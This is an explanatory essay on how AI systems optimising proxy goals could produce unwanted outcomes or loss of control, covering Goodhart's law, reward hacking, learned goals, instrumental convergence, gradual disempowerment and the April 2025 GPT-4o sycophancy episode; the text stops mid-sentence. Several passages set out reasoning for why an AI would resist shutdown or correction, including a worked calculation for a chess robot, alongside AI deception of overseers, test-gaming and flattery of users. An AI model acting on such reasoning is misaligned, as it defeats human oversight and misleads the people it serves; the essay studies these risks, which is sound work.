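# The risk that AI systems optimising a proxy goal produce outcomes no one wanted

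## What a proxy goal is and how the argument runs

In AI safety research, a proxy goal is a measurable stand-in for something that people want but cannot fully state or measure. Developers rely on proxies because training needs a score, and most of what people care about has no ready-made score. The worry is that a capable system that pursues a proxy hard enough will produce results nobody wanted, and that in the worst case people will permanently lose control of it. This could happen without the system being malicious or conscious. Managers and central bankers encountered the same problem well before AI researchers did, and a university department can illustrate it.

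In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth describes a department that wants successful research and therefore measures, and tries to maximise, its number of publications. This helps at first but eventually makes the research worse. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the department has 120 weeks of research time a year and a thorough paper takes twelve. It writes ten good papers a year but leaves two of them unpublished. When the university starts paying per paper, the department publishes those two as well, and the research is better for it. An eleventh paper, however, would take time away from the other ten. By spending only four weeks on each paper, the department can triple its count to thirty, but most of the papers are variations on one another and the research is worse than it was at ten.

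Suppose an employer wants successful research and pays its staff a bonus based on how many papers they publish. Successful research is the *true goal*, meaning what the people concerned want, including whatever they have not written down or cannot measure. The number of publications is the *proxy goal*, or *proxy*. An *optimiser* is a process or system that searches among options for those that score highest on some goal. In this example, the optimiser is the staff, who decide how to spend their time. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the optimiser searches. It increases with a larger bonus, cleverer staff or more years under the bonus scheme. In AI, it usually increases with more training, more candidate answers to choose from, or a more capable system.

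Counting papers is reasonable, because originality is hard to measure and a count is easy to make and gives the department something to base decisions on. Proxies can go wrong in different ways. A proxy can leave something out, as the count leaves out originality. It can include everything that matters but combine it too crudely, like a formula that gives a book and a short note one point each. Or it can measure something else that merely tends to accompany the true goal, such as grant income. Talking about a true goal does not require putting a number on human values, since Neth's main argument needs only that some outcomes are better than others. He sets aside the question of how to weigh one person's interests against another's, which is a serious problem even with perfect measurements.

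### Goodhart's law

The department illustrates Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, put forward the original version in a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1976. Goodhart had helped to find what looked like a stable statistical relationship between the money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct limits on lending in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship broke down for the Bank's preferred measure of money. Other central banks had similar trouble, almost always worst with the measure they had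 chosen to guide policy. Goodhart summed this up in a half-joking footnote, quoted in *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999): a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Steele gives the example of wedding ring sales, which may well predict births a year or so later. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would have children anyway.

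The economists' version differs from the one that matters for AI. In Steele's account, the regularity is real, but it depends on how people behave under existing policy, and they behave differently when the policy changes. An AI system's proxy can fail even if nobody changes their behaviour, because a search that keeps whatever scores highest may arrive at options quite unlike the ones where people first saw the score and the true goal go together.

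### Where an AI model's goals come from

Developers make a current general-purpose model in several stages, which do not all use the same score. In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. The model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it outputs a probability for every word fragment that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that did come next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right fragment. This score rewards accurate prediction of what people wrote and has no term for whether the text was true or useful.

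The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, training in which behaviour that receives a higher numerical reward becomes more likely. The Works in Progress magazine article *AI from Superintelligence to ChatGPT* (2022), written for general readers, describes it as a software agent taking actions and adjusting to the feedback. For a language model, the reward commonly comes from one of two sources.

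Human judgement is the older source. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. Its scores serve as a proxy for human approval on the many answers that no person reads. The other source is automatic testing. Software checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, or runs a program the model has written and counts how many tests the program passes.

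Developers often penalise a model during training for moving too far from the model they started with. They usually measure this change with the *KL divergence*, which is the sum, over all possible outputs *x*, of *p*(*x*) · log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)), where *p* is the trained model's probability distribution and *q* is the starting model's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. Researchers also use it as a rough gauge of how much optimisation pressure the training has applied.

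People can approve of bad advice, and software can pass its tests without working properly. For instance, a program could recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers without computing anything. This would be *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. These later stages of training have become more important. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred independent experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. Users then add their own instructions, which leave out most of what they care about.

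### Two ways to end up with a wrong goal

One way this happens is through a *misspecified objective*, a stated goal or reward that differs from the true goal. The publication count is an example. The people in charge specified the wrong goal, and the staff pursued it.

The other way can occur even when the objective is right. Suppose a university rewards good research and nothing else. A young researcher spends five years in a group where good work always wins praise from senior colleagues, and comes to care about the praise. During those years, wanting praise leads to the same work as wanting to do good research. Then the researcher moves to a group whose senior people admire showy work, and starts producing showy work. Similarly, a trained system's *learned goal*, the goal it in fact pursues, can differ from the objective used to train it.

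*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls the task of getting the objective right *outer alignment* and the task of getting the system's learned goal to match that objective *inner alignment*. Developers control the objective directly, by writing a formula or by training a model to supply the score. They can't directly control the goal the system learns, because training selects a system for its outputs, whatever goal produced them. Two systems that behave alike on the training data get the same score, even if they would behave differently elsewhere.

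Hubinger and colleagues were describing a "mesa-optimiser", a trained model that itself searches through possible outputs or plans according to an explicit internal objective. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) notes that training may or may not produce one. "Learned goal" is a looser term that also covers a model with stable tendencies but no inner search. A goal may also change after training. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls this "goal drift" and compares it to the way people pick up and lose goals over a lifetime.

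A better reward fixes a misspecified objective but may leave a bad learned goal unchanged. People who worry about AI less often mention that a model trained on a faulty score may not have adopted that score as its goal, and might behave better than the score would lead us to expect.

### The five premises

Written out in full, the argument that proxies could lead to catastrophe has five premises.

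1. The goal that people give an AI system, or that it learns in training, is only a proxy for the true goal.
2. Strong optimisation pulls the proxy and the true goal apart.
3. Capable systems will optimise strongly, and across the world at large rather than inside one narrow task.
4. Such systems will gain or keep the means to go on, and will resist correction.
5. People will not notice the wrong goal and repair it in time.

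If all five premises hold, the outcome is something nobody wanted and nobody can reverse. At its most severe, this is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "loss of control", where AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. If only premises 1 and 2 hold, the outcome is far more ordinary, such as a bad bonus scheme that the university drops after a few poor years. The argument needs all five premises, so someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give the whole argument about a 33% chance.

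Premise 1 is the easiest to grant, since anyone who could write down the true goal would have little need for a proxy. Premise 2 does not follow from it. A proxy may track the true goal near the starting point but not further away, or the two may peak at the same point. Researchers have done a good deal of formal work to try to state the conditions under which each case holds.

Premise 3 contains two claims, one about strength and one about reach. Neth supports the first by noting that developers train AI systems with large and growing amounts of computing power, and the second by noting that a system used all over the planet can do far more damage with a failing proxy than one person can. The catastrophic version of the argument, however, involves more than wide use. Works in Progress repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask an AI system to reverse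 ocean acidification and it develops a catalyst that does so but uses up most of the oxygen in the atmosphere. That system acts on the whole world in pursuit of a single target, whereas a chatbot with a hundred million users affects the world through a hundred million small conversations and need not have any plan for it. Showing that an AI system has the chatbot's kind of reach therefore does not show that it has the kind in Russell's example.

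Premises 4 and 5 are reasons why the obvious answer to the first three, letting the system run and switching it off when things get worse, might fail. Premise 4 rests on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, are useful for very different final goals. On this reasoning, a system would have reason to avoid shutdown even without a separate wish to survive, because being switched off would interfere with whatever goal it was pursuing.

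Premise 5 concerns the people who can switch the system off. To act, they have to know that things are getting worse, and Neth points out that this is hard when the true goal includes things they cannot measure. The harm may come late, and other causes may hide it or be blamed for it. Hendrycks and colleagues add deception, by which they mean AI systems that appear to be under control when they are not. Deception would make premise 5 more likely to hold for the same systems that satisfy premise 4.

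### Who accepts which premise

Four positions cover most of the disagreement. The table gives each in its usual form, though individual writers mix them.

| Position | 1. Only a proxy | 2. Proxy and true goal part | 3. Strong, worldwide optimisation | 4. Keeps the means, resists correction | 5. No repair in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster from a fixed goal | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
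| Gradual harm | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts, for many systems taken together | Does not need it | Accepts |
| Not optimisers of this kind | Accepts | Accepts, for strong optimisers | Denies | Denies | Mostly denies |
| Repair as faults appear | Accepts | Accepts | Divided | Mostly denies | Denies |

The first position is the classic one, developed by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and Russell. It requires more proof than the other positions because it depends on a strong form of every premise.

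On the gradual view, many systems each improve something measurable, such as sales or test scores, while the things nobody measures decline. No single system has to seize control. The obstacles to correction are mostly human, since firms profit from the systems and public bodies come to depend on them. Neth allows for a mild version of this, remarking that a government might have legal or institutional reasons to keep optimising a proxy that is already failing.

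People who think trained AI systems are not optimisers of this kind can accept nearly all the abstract claims about proxies, but they deny that those claims describe the systems people actually build. If a trained model is more like a large collection of learned habits than a search for the highest-scoring state of the world, premise 3 fails and premise 4 loses most of its support. Neth himself calls it controversial to model AI systems as maximisers of a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes), and leaves that debate aside.

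The last position is that a wrong goal is an engineering fault, which developers will notice first in weak systems, where it does little harm, and will correct before stronger systems arrive. It differs from the classic view largely on whether developers will notice the fault before the system becomes able to hide it or stop them from correcting it.

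## The case that strong optimisation of a fixed goal ends in disaster

The classic version of the argument developed over about fifty years, starting with a warning about machines that learn. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described draughts programs that chose moves by adding up factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. Some also reviewed past games and adjusted the weight of each factor. After ten to twenty hours of this, they could beat their programmers. Wiener concluded that a machine could follow a strategy its designers had not foreseen and might not understand until the machine had finished.

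A person who can stop the machine also has to know when to stop it. Wiener compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the muscles work but the patient can't stand, because the brain gets no information about where the limbs are. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production might go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also thought that armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear war. Nobody could train the machines on real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules while the country was destroyed.

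Wiener warned that if people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". In his bottle factory example, the factory doesn't resist its owner. The owner just finds out about the problem too late, so this part of the case doesn't assume that machines protect themselves. It also leaves room for a fairly ordinary remedy, building machines that people can check and stop in time. Wiener suspected that this would get harder. He compared a clever machine to a clever slave and argued that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, but he did not explain how a machine would come to disobey.

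### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Wiener's essay is full of stories about wishes that come true in terrible ways, including the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the bottle. Stuart Russell gave a more mathematical reason to expect such results in his 2014 contribution to *The Myth of AI*, a discussion on the Edge website that Neth quotes. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, and its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". "Unconstrained" means that nothing in the objective limits the variable's value. If someone asks a self-driving car for the quickest possible trip to the airport and nothing else, the best speed is as fast as the car can go, because each extra kilometre per hour saves time and nothing in the request counts against it.

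Neth uses a small example to show how limited resources produce the same effect. Suppose people care about two things, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), and the true value of a situation is *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each further unit of happiness or beauty therefore doubles the resources devoted to it. People start with 3 of each, which uses 16 of the 20 available units of resources, and they ask a system to maximise happiness because they cannot measure beauty. The table shows one route the system could take, using the spare resources first.

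| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Beauty partly given up | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Maximum happiness | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The first step is a real improvement. After that, the system can increase happiness only by taking resources away from beauty, and the same gain in happiness takes away more and more beauty. The last quarter of a unit of happiness takes away two units of beauty. A system that counts only happiness will still make this trade, because it will give up any amount of beauty for any gain in happiness. A system that counted both would not make this trade, and would settle at about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64.

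The bad outcome depends on the resource limit, because without it the system could raise happiness indefinitely and leave beauty unchanged. It also depends on the system continuing to the end, since stopping at the second row would have left everyone better off. Russell was right to write "often", because optimisation does not favour changing a variable that has no effect on the objective, and some of the things people leave out will improve along with the things they mention. Later theorems on omitted attributes are attempts to specify exactly when the bad outcome occurs.

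### How much would be lost

In Neth's example, the outcome with the most happiness still has about 64% of the best achievable value. That would be a serious loss, but on the classic view the loss would be much greater. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), the best-known attempt to explain why, claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail.

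Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind that had nearly all human values but lacked the desire not to do the same thing over and over might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. In another example, a mind cares about the feelings people enjoy but not about what those feelings are about, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one value whose omission alone would be disastrous, though he doesn't claim this of every value.

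A change to Neth's example illustrates the difference between a bad loss and a total one. If true value is *x* multiplied by *y*, instead of *x* plus *y*, the starting point is worth 9 and the point of maximum happiness is worth nothing. Yudkowsky's cases are persuasive to the extent that human values combine by multiplication. This seems plausible for boredom, since it is hard to regard a million years of one repeated afternoon as most of a good future. It seems less plausible for other things, such as music. A future without music would be worse than one with it, but few people would call it worthless.

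Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent system need not find endless repetition pointless, because boredom is a product of human evolution. A system that maximises a different goal has reason to explore only until it finds a good enough option, and then to repeat that option. It could know all about human boredom and still have no reason to act on it. He says that his full defence relies on about three quarters of what he had written on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, so in the essay he states his position more than he proves it. The prediction also depends on some system having the power to shape the future almost completely according to one set of goals.

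### The paperclip maximiser

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. To show that such a system need not have humanlike motives, he imagines one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If programmers created it by mistake, it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

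Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might have no rival, partly because the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. He also argued that it would keep its goal, because a system whose top goal is X has a reason not to replace it with Y if it expects the change to make X less likely. This argument applies only to a system with a definite top goal, and Bostrom accepted that people may not have one.

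He regarded this last argument as good news, because it meant that a superintelligence that started out friendly would stay friendly. He gave this as a reason to build systems with explicit top goals. He also concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people developed superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help with other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology. So accepting the paperclip maximiser argument did not originally mean favouring slower development.

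In the same paper, Bostrom suggested asking a superintelligence to work out what people really meant by a request. He is more pessimistic about this approach in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he uses the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who stated it. A system told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent smiles. It may understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is only to produce smiles. Better understanding of people therefore doesn't remove the problem unless the system's goal gives it a reason to use that understanding as they would wish.

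### From a wrong goal to resisting shutdown

The remaining step in the argument is that a system with the wrong goal would resist correction. Omohundro set out the standard reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). By "drives" he means tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference talk about the paper, he works through the example of a robot that only "wants" to play chess, meaning that it compares possible actions by how much good chess they lead to.

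A chess robot can't play once it is switched off, so actions that let someone switch it off score badly. More computing power would improve its play. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's site, points out that money would too, because it could buy chess books and lessons. Copies of the robot in different places would protect against the loss of any one. The robot also has reason to prevent anyone from changing its goal from chess to draughts, because its future self would then stop playing chess. None of these steps depends on anything special about chess, and Bostrom later named the pattern instrumental convergence.

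Omohundro also argued that AI systems would become optimisers, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, using up fuel without ending up anywhere better. Markets and evolution remove such inconsistencies only when a rival is exploiting them. A system able to redesign itself could look for all of them in advance, and would have reason to. According to a theorem in economics, an agent with no such inconsistencies acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro inferred that self-improving systems would end up close to this, whatever their original design.

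Unlike the chess robot, an ordinary chess program chooses only among legal moves on a board, so it can't choose to disable its off switch. Omohundro's reasoning applies only to a system that plans actions in the wider world and has a model of that world that includes itself and the people who can switch it off. A system could be far better than any human at chess or at designing proteins without planning this way or having such a model.

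The robot's goal also has to extend far enough into the future for being switched off to interfere with it. If the goal is to win the game in progress, the robot's owner can switch it off that night without affecting the goal, but if it is to win as many games as possible over all time, switching the robot off prevents nearly all the wins it could have had.

Even a robot with a long-term goal will resist shutdown only when resisting serves that goal better than cooperating. Suppose a chess-maximising robot's owner plans to scrap it, and resisting would give it a one in ten chance of survival. It would resist, because a small chance of playing more chess is better than none. Now suppose the owner wants to switch it off for just one week a year, for maintenance, and will scrap it only if it resists and fails. Cooperating guarantees it 51 weeks of chess a year. Resisting could get it 52, but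 is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 98%. A weak robot would therefore cooperate and a sufficiently strong one might not, even if both had the same goal. This is one reason why people who hold the classic view are not much reassured when weaker systems behave well.

The drives have exceptions. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of a system that aims to use as few resources as possible. Omohundro mentions an agent that might gain from changing its own goals, because adding a taste for revenge and making it known could deter attackers. He thought designers could prevent the harmful behaviour with enough care, and his definition of a drive allows for this with the word "unless". Later theorems on power-seeking state parts of his reasoning more exactly for idealised agents.

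One of Omohundro's warnings has become more relevant over time. A chess robot would probably keep a count of its wins in memory, and if its goal were to maximise that count, it could change the number without ever playing. Omohundro's solution was to define the goal in terms of what happens in the world. That makes sense if a programmer writes the goal down, but it is much less clear how to do it for a system that gets its goals from training.

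### When training replaces programming

In 2003, Bostrom worried that programmers might make a big mistake in designing an AI's goal system. Developers of current models don't design a goal system, so over the past decade or so the worry has shifted from badly written objectives to learned goals that nobody chose and nobody knows how to read from the model.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, argues that highly capable systems trained like today's models could learn to deceive people to get higher reward, and that they could acquire internal goals that carry over to situations unlike those in training and pursue those goals by seeking power. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares training with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants,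 yet it produced people who love sweet food and use contraception. On this view, even a perfect training objective would not be enough, because the system could still end up with different goals. The comparison has limits, since developers can at least try to inspect and correct a system during training, which evolution could not do.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives the most systematic recent version of this argument. It calls the common belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption", and argues that this belief is almost certainly false in practice. It divides the gap between the trained model and the ideal one into three parts. Approximation error arises because a model of limited size can't represent every possible function. Estimation error arises because developers train the model on a limited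 sample of situations, not on everything it will meet in use. Optimisation error arises because training stops before it has found the best available settings.

Estimation error matters most for learned goals, because it changes what the model is effectively trained to do. In an example from Maier and colleagues, a vision model learns to recognise insects from natural photographs, in which the insects are usually surrounded by leaves. It comes to associate leaves with insects and fails when an insect appears against a different background. More data would eliminate some wrong rules like this one, but never all of them.

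Maier and colleagues add the older problem that the objective was only a proxy. They cite mathematical results on Goodhart's law in which a gap between the proxy and the true goal can be harmless or disastrous under strong optimisation, depending on how often very large errors occur. They argue that the disastrous case is a plausible default for a general-purpose system, because the proxy leaves so many dimensions free along which the gap can grow. They also argue that instrumental convergence gives the system a reason to resist correction. Developers can't just train that tendency away, on this argument, because they would have to define it precisely in the objective, and training might still fail to instil that objective. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit how far they optimise such systems, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model.

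The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, though it contains one mistake. Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as zero or more, but optimisation error, as they measure it, can be negative, because a model that stops short of fitting its training examples perfectly sometimes does better on new ones. The total gap still can't fall below zero, and in practice it will almost never be exactly zero. But it may be small. An image classifier that mislabels one photograph in a thousand violates the Objective Satisfaction Assumption without causing any loss of control.

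So the catastrophic conclusion depends on the later steps, which are less secure. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that treating the disastrous case as the default is a judgement of plausibility, and the results they cite cover only particular families of probability distributions. They also accept that researchers only partly understand how agency emerges in trained systems. And if training reliably fails to produce a model that maximises its objective, they need a further argument to show that it produces one that strongly maximises something else.

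The proposed limit is hard to apply. Maier and colleagues insist that nobody can know in advance where the breaking point lies. If they are right, a developer who wanted to stop early enough would not know whether the current model was well short of the limit or already past it.

### Whether uncertainty would make such a system cautious

*AGI is likely to be cautious*, an essay on the LessWrong forum about artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can), disputes Russell's claim about extreme values. In textbook optimisation, a search can try any value of any variable and then change it back, but in the real world many changes are irreversible and no agent knows everything about its surroundings. Before turning the solar system into paperclips, a very intelligent system would have to consider whether undiscovered physics might ruin the plan, or whether a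 distant rival might notice and destroy it. The essay predicts that such a system would mostly gather knowledge, protect itself and keep its options open, and would make paperclips only from resources it was sure it could spare.

This is a good objection to the idea that a machine would start dismantling the planet as soon as it is switched on, but a much weaker reason to expect people to be safe. The system's caution protects the supply of paperclips, and it protects people only if they affect that supply. The essay concedes this, noting that a cautious system might store human DNA in case people turned out to be useful later, after which killing everyone would no longer count as irreversible.

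In the comments under the essay, several readers point out that caution can itself be a reason to take control. One suggests that a system might use much of the Earth's resources to build a better telescope for studying the distant universe, and make sure nobody could shut it down in the meantime. Another notes that it could gain unbreakable control of the planet without killing anyone, and decide later whether it needed people. On this reasoning, humans are one more source of uncertainty, and a careful maximiser has reason to bring them under control early.

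Caution would help people more if the system were too weak to take control. The system might then do better to cooperate and wait, like the robot facing a week of maintenance, and this would give people time to discover that something was wrong. How useful that time would be depends on whether they could recognise a wrong goal in a system that was behaving well.

Another suggestion in the same comments is to avoid building any system whose goal concerns the total number of paperclips in the universe. One reader proposes splitting the work into short tasks, such as laying out a factory floor or bending a single wire, each with a time limit and no memory kept afterwards. Such a system would lack the long planning horizon that Omohundro's argument assumes. Other commenters doubt that most valuable work can be divided this way, and that developers would keep such limits if the limits made the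 systems less capable. Commercial incentives do work against them. Maier and colleagues observe that leading AI companies are trying to build systems that act with more autonomy, because such systems have economic, scientific and military potential.

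## The case that the harm comes gradually, through many measurable targets

The classic argument depends on a system strong enough to resist the people who built it. Other writers think people could lose control without such a system, through thousands of separate systems that each improve something measurable for a company, a government or a police force. The best-known version is the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), a forum post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The second part covers AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

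### Getting what you can measure

Christiano starts with the difference between persuading people and helping them. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages, quickly find out which ones work, and keep those. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the advice was good. Trial and error isn't enough here, so whoever advises Bob has to understand why the advice should help.

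Institutions already favour goals they can measure over related goals that are harder to measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell how much crime it has prevented, and a government can survey people's satisfaction more easily than it can find out whether they are living good lives. Christiano argues that machine learning will increase this imbalance, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for any goal that comes with a score. In his account, goals that are hard to measure fall behind, and so does human discussion about what kind of future people want, which is how people currently steer towards such goals.

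Optimising a measure can then make it less accurate. Suppose a city has 10,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them, giving a count of 5,000. Preventing 1,000 crimes would reduce the count to 4,500. Making the reporting form so tedious that victims report only 40% of crimes would reduce it to 4,000 without preventing any. A system that searches for whatever lowers the count most will choose the tedious form. If the city adds a survey asking residents how safe they feel, the system would score better by creating a false sense of security. Similarly, Christiano expects firms to make their profits increasingly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators.

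He accepts that people will fix such problems "for a while" by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. But eventually the systems become too complicated for people to repair by reasoning about them, so the repairs also depend on trial and error, which needs its own measure of success. The many systems pursuing the existing targets would also oppose large repairs. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, because people really would be getting richer for some time.

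This argument assumes that AI systems' ability to influence results improves faster than people's ability to judge them. But AI could also make hard-to-measure goals easier to judge, for example by checking police records against hospital admissions, and Christiano doesn't show that these improvements would always be slower.

In replies to comments on the post, he also wrote that AI systems would probably take over outright soon after things went badly wrong, perhaps within about a year, so he didn't see the gradual version as a complete alternative to a takeover. He focused on the earlier period because people could still change the outcome then. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

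### Why institutions serve people at all

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people influence them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to keep them running. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for work has stayed around 60% for over a century. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do before it dies out.

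This explains why profit has been a tolerable proxy for human welfare. A firm that pursues only profit still has to sell things to people and hire them. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people would earn little in wages and, unless governments redistributed the proceeds, have little to spend. Pursuing profit could then lead firms to serve other AI-run firms instead of people. The link between profit and welfare would have held only under the old conditions, like the statistical pattern that Goodhart found in the demand for money.

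Competition could cause this without anyone intending it. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that don't, and states to face similar pressure from rival states. In the milder outcome, people remain wealthy but have less and less say over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Each AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked, so getting every system's goal right would not be enough to prevent these outcomes.

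Kulveit and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and giving the money to citizens, because it makes citizens dependent on the state at the same time as the state stops depending on them. They point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments can be less responsive because they need fewer taxes. Norway is a counterexample, since it stayed a democracy after it found oil. But Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, so it doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither.

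The argument that harm comes gradually depends on AI replacing people in almost every role, including the roles from which they could object. No country has reached that point, so the argument is hard to assess. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people gradually lose power. That assumption is questionable, because people who are losing their incomes but can still vote might well interrupt that progress.

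### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media feeds offer some evidence about the earlier steps. In the usual account, given in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, a platform treats time spent on it as a sign that people value what they see, but they may also stay longer because a post has enraged them. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or staying on it for at least two minutes.

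Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's algorithm gave users what they wanted. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American users, the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (nearly half the typical spread in the chronological feed), and more hostility to the user's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations.

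When asked whether they wanted to see such tweets, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political choices lower, by 0.18. Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what users said they wanted, except in politics. Twitter's own experiments would not have revealed this exception, because they had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site.

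Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but it became less partisan almost entirely by leaving out tweets from the other political side. A better measure can therefore create a new problem. The study looked at a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

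Studies of lasting effects on users have found less. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment during the 2020 US election that moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more untrustworthy content on both. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that reducing reshared posts, or posts from like-minded sources, didn't change attitudes either.

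These results are good evidence that switching off an algorithm for a few months does not make people less hostile. They are weaker evidence about the effect of algorithms on society, because everyone else was still writing posts for the algorithmic feed.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off for people who had been using the algorithmic feed had no comparable effect, partly because the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is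 off.

Neither switch significantly affected hostility between parties, party loyalty or wellbeing. A small shift in political opinion is not a harm in itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the algorithm left people worse off. But it shows that removing an algorithm may not undo its effects, which matters for anyone who plans to correct mistakes later.

### The chatbot that flattered its users

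On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI had seen the problem by Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, covering such things as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main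 reward signal that was keeping sycophancy in check.

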